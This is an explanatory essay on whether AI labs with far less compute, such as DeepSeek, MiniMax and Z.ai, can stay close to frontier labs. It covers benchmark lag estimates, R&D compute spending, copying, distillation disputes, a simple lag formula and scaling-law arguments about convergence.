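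He also argued that cheaper training doesn't help the poorer company catch up. If a method halves the cost of a given result, a richer laboratory will spend the same money and train a better model, because better models are worth so much. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its rivals can use them too. He thought DeepSeek's timing with R1 was lucky, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected that few companies could keep up once companies were spending hundreds of millions on it.

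Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips would put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the large American laboratories in total compute. That counts against the view that DeepSeek succeeded with almost nothing, and it makes the episode a poor test of what a laboratory with a tenth of their compute can do. Amodei had an interest in the outcome, since his company, Anthropic, sells closed models and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

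### What happened next

He was right that cheaper training would not reduce spending, which has since risen steeply at Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek soon provided evidence for his view of R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening, and attributed this partly to open developers spending too little compute on post-training. DeepSeek raised its post-training budget from 0.2% of the cost of the main training for V3 to more than 10% for V3.2.

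DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at about 10^25 FLOP, three times V3's compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro was slightly worse at reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which DeepSeek took to mean that it was three to six months behind.

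A week later CAISI put the lag at about eight months, finding that V4-Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a statistical model much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. V4-Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

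| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
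| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Most of V4-Pro's lag came from hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report covers none of the three, and the questions in the last two are not public. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so different weights could shorten the lag considerably. But CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek chose its own. CAISI's estimate applies only to the preview. DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on August 13 and said it was much better at agent tasks, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026).

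CAISI also found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. A steady lead like this fits neither interpretation well. DeepSeek's savings did not bring it to the frontier, even after it tripled its training compute. But the window Amodei expected to close rapidly was still open 15 months later, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all producing good reasoning models.

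DeepSeek's price advantage has become modest. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as capable and cost at most slightly more per token. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Comparing this price gap with the one between R1 and o1 exaggerates how much the advantage shrank, because o1 was expensive and CAISI looked for a cheap model. Even so, a customer in 2026 could get a model about as capable as V4-Pro from OpenAI for a similar price.

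## Can a laboratory with a tenth of the compute keep up?

A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can probably stay within a year of them, and within about six months if it uses its chips several times more efficiently than they do. To match them, it would have to be ten times as efficient, and there is little evidence that any laboratory is. If the compute gap stays the same size, a simple calculation gives a steady lag, similar to the eight months that CAISI found.

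### The size of the gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Z.ai are both Chinese companies that publish model weights.

A laboratory's R&D compute covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of each company's final runs. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

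| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

By these figures, OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35-fold and Z.ai 23-fold, so "a tenth of the compute" overstates what either laboratory had. But the periods differ, and Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns. For final runs alone, the ratios fall to 15 for MiniMax and 18 for Z.ai.

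A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find out which ones work at scale. A follower that already knew which ones work could skip those experiments and pay for the same final runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's budget, since final runs made up 9.6% of it. The follower might learn this from papers, rumors, the behavior of the leaders' models, or just the news that something is possible.

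Followers should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but about 40% of its training compute went to a single video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12% (90% confidence interval 6–24%). That may be too low, because Denain and Wu could not subtract video research from the total. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and are too uncertain to settle the matter. A high share could also mean that a company can't afford the experiments it needs.

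### Better methods, invented or copied

Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three ways to make up for a tenfold compute gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each helps only if it benefits the follower more than the leader, because the gap stays tenfold if both adopt the same method.

A shortage of compute does encourage invention. DeepSeek developed the memory compression used in V3 and the training method used for R1, which scores each answer against a group average. A laboratory with small training runs also loses less when a risky design fails. But it takes a lot of compute to find out whether an idea still works at scale, and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google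 and OpenAI developed most of the big innovations of recent years, including reasoning models. Ho therefore thinks that if anyone has an advantage in invention, the leaders do.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open models could still take the lead through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge expert models trained by different groups, or a hundredfold fall in training costs. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China because its laboratories build so openly on each other's work. But he expects open models to stay six to nine months behind.

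Laboratories can copy an advance quickly. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. Several laboratories likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

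However, a follower that learns a new method on the day of a release still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the leader has a three-month head start. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their R&D compute on things other than final training runs, so they still need experiments even though they can copy. The leaders copy too, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring researchers from poorer laboratories, and they can examine DeepSeek's published models. Ho doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

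### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation favors the follower more clearly, because a leader has little to gain from imitating a weaker model. Strictly, the term means training on a stronger model's full output probabilities, but most people now use it for training on only the text that model generates, which is usually all an outsider can get.

DeepSeek tested how much a smaller model can learn this way by fine-tuning several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples made with R1 (some 4 billion tokens).

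| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

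Even the smallest model solved most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that a model gets its knowledge from its original training.

How much compute distillation saves depends just as much on the test. Ho estimated that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. For broad capabilities he guessed a several-fold saving, based on looser evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

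How much Chinese laboratories distill from American models is in dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly collected 13 million of them and DeepSeek 150,000. If each exchange averaged roughly 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, many times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used on those models.

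The accusations grew in September. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement." OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound."

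The counts come from a company that competes with the accused and cites distillation as a reason for export controls. The American think tank SCSP, which is itself worried about distillation, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts. It adds that one cannot tell homegrown progress from gains due to distillation by looking at benchmark scores.

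The next few releases may provide better evidence. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defenses had cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, models trained since then should fall further behind, unless their developers can get enough data from other American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than a month after the report, too soon to show whether this is happening.

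Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less relevant because models now learn so much from their own trial and error in reinforcement learning. But a strong model can help with that too. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and said distillers also collect tasks to train on. A more basic limit is that distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. To pass the leader, the follower needs better methods of its own or more compute.

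Ho concluded that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold gap in compute. He thought distillation narrows the gap several-fold and the other two do little for the follower in particular. He called his evidence limited and did not rule out that another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change the answer.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

A simple calculation shows how a follower can stay the same number of months behind without ever closing the compute gap. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that it grows by a factor of g each year for both laboratories. The leader has G times as much raw compute, and the follower gets E times as much out of each unit, perhaps through distillation. To reach the leader's current level, the follower's effective compute must grow by a factor of G/E, which takes

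lag in years = ln(G/E) ÷ ln(g)

With G = 10 and g = 10, a follower with no extra efficiency (E = 1) is 12 months behind. With E = 3 it is about 6 months behind, and with E = 10 it catches up.

A g of 10 is a round number. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold. Multiplying the two gives a g of 14, which shortens the 12 months to about ten and a half.

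The formula can also be used to estimate the efficiency, E, that followers would need to explain the measured lags. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. With a tenfold compute gap, either figure implies an E of between 4 and 5, in line with Ho's several-fold saving. CAISI's eight-month estimate implies an E of only about 2. But if the compute ratio is 23 or 35, as the R&D budgets suggest, a four-month lag would require an E of roughly 11 to 16. Either followers save a great deal by skipping experiments, or the benchmarks understate their lag.

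The lag lengthens if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. For example, if the follower's effective compute grew eightfold a year and the leader's tenfold, the lag would lengthen by a little over a month every year. Ho guessed that the compute ratio between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much by April 2026, but he saw reasons to expect it to rise. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and China may eventually catch up in chipmaking.

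The lag would also grow if E fell, as it could if leaders blocked distillation or used their best models to speed up their own research. It would grow, too, if progress slowed for everyone. With g = 4, a tenfold gap takes 20 months to make up instead of 12.

### Do the leaders keep their advantage?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argued that cheaper training does not by itself threaten the leaders, a point Amodei later made about DeepSeek. Cheaper training lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training also means that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model (the performance effect). Old capabilities therefore spread while the biggest spenders keep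 discovering new ones first. Followers can catch up, however, on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson think that diminishing returns act much like such a ceiling for language models in general. They use a standard scaling law,

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

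where C is effective compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More compute pushes L toward 1.7 but never below it. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. Better chips and algorithms help both. The difference in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks toward zero.

Measured in months, though, the developer on the fixed budget falls further and further behind. Its effective compute grows about fourfold a year while the leader's grows 14-fold, so it needs almost ten years to reach the level the leader reaches in five. The gap in loss between them shrinks even as the gap in time grows, so evidence of a steady lag in months neither confirms nor refutes the convergence argument.

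How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, proves that the leader's and follower's scores always converge on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On measures without a limit, the leader can stay ahead forever. Under the scaling law above, a model with ten times the compute makes about 30% fewer errors. If the follower's model gets 99% of steps right, the leader's gets 99.3%, which hardly matters to someone who checks every step. But on a long task that a single error can ruin, the leader's model can take about 43% more steps with the same chance of success. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to have both kinds of use, and warn that even gaps that eventually close tend to widen first.

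These models assume that better algorithms help every developer equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that. They trained small models with two architectures, the Transformer behind today's language models and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending such trends, they estimated that algorithmic progress since 2012 had made training about 3,400 times more efficient at 2023's typical compute budgets, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for a developer with about a millionth as much compute.

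This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted scaling laws to data on past models, found that scale had a negligible effect on algorithmic gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past innovations favored large scale but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited larger models. If so, laboratories with little compute might find methods that suit smaller ones. In any case, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute is still a very large developer and would miss only a small part of the benefit.

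### Decisions to publish or withhold

Much of this analysis assumes that a developer has only the models it can train itself. If a rich laboratory publishes the weights of a frontier model, the gap between open and closed models closes immediately, regardless of what other open developers can afford to train.

Companies change their minds about whether to release their models' weights. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward." By April 2026, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep the weights of its next model private, though it said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Baidu moved in the opposite direction, opening its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed, and it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights,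 Bloomberg reported.

Some companies have business reasons to publish open models. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, hoping the models will increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. But a rich owner does not guarantee a leading open model. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centers, published the weights of Ergo, which is further behind the frontier than the best model from Moonshot, a much smaller company.

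The leading laboratories can keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves rivals with weaker models to distill. But they pay for their compute partly by selling access, and a model that most customers cannot use brings in less money.
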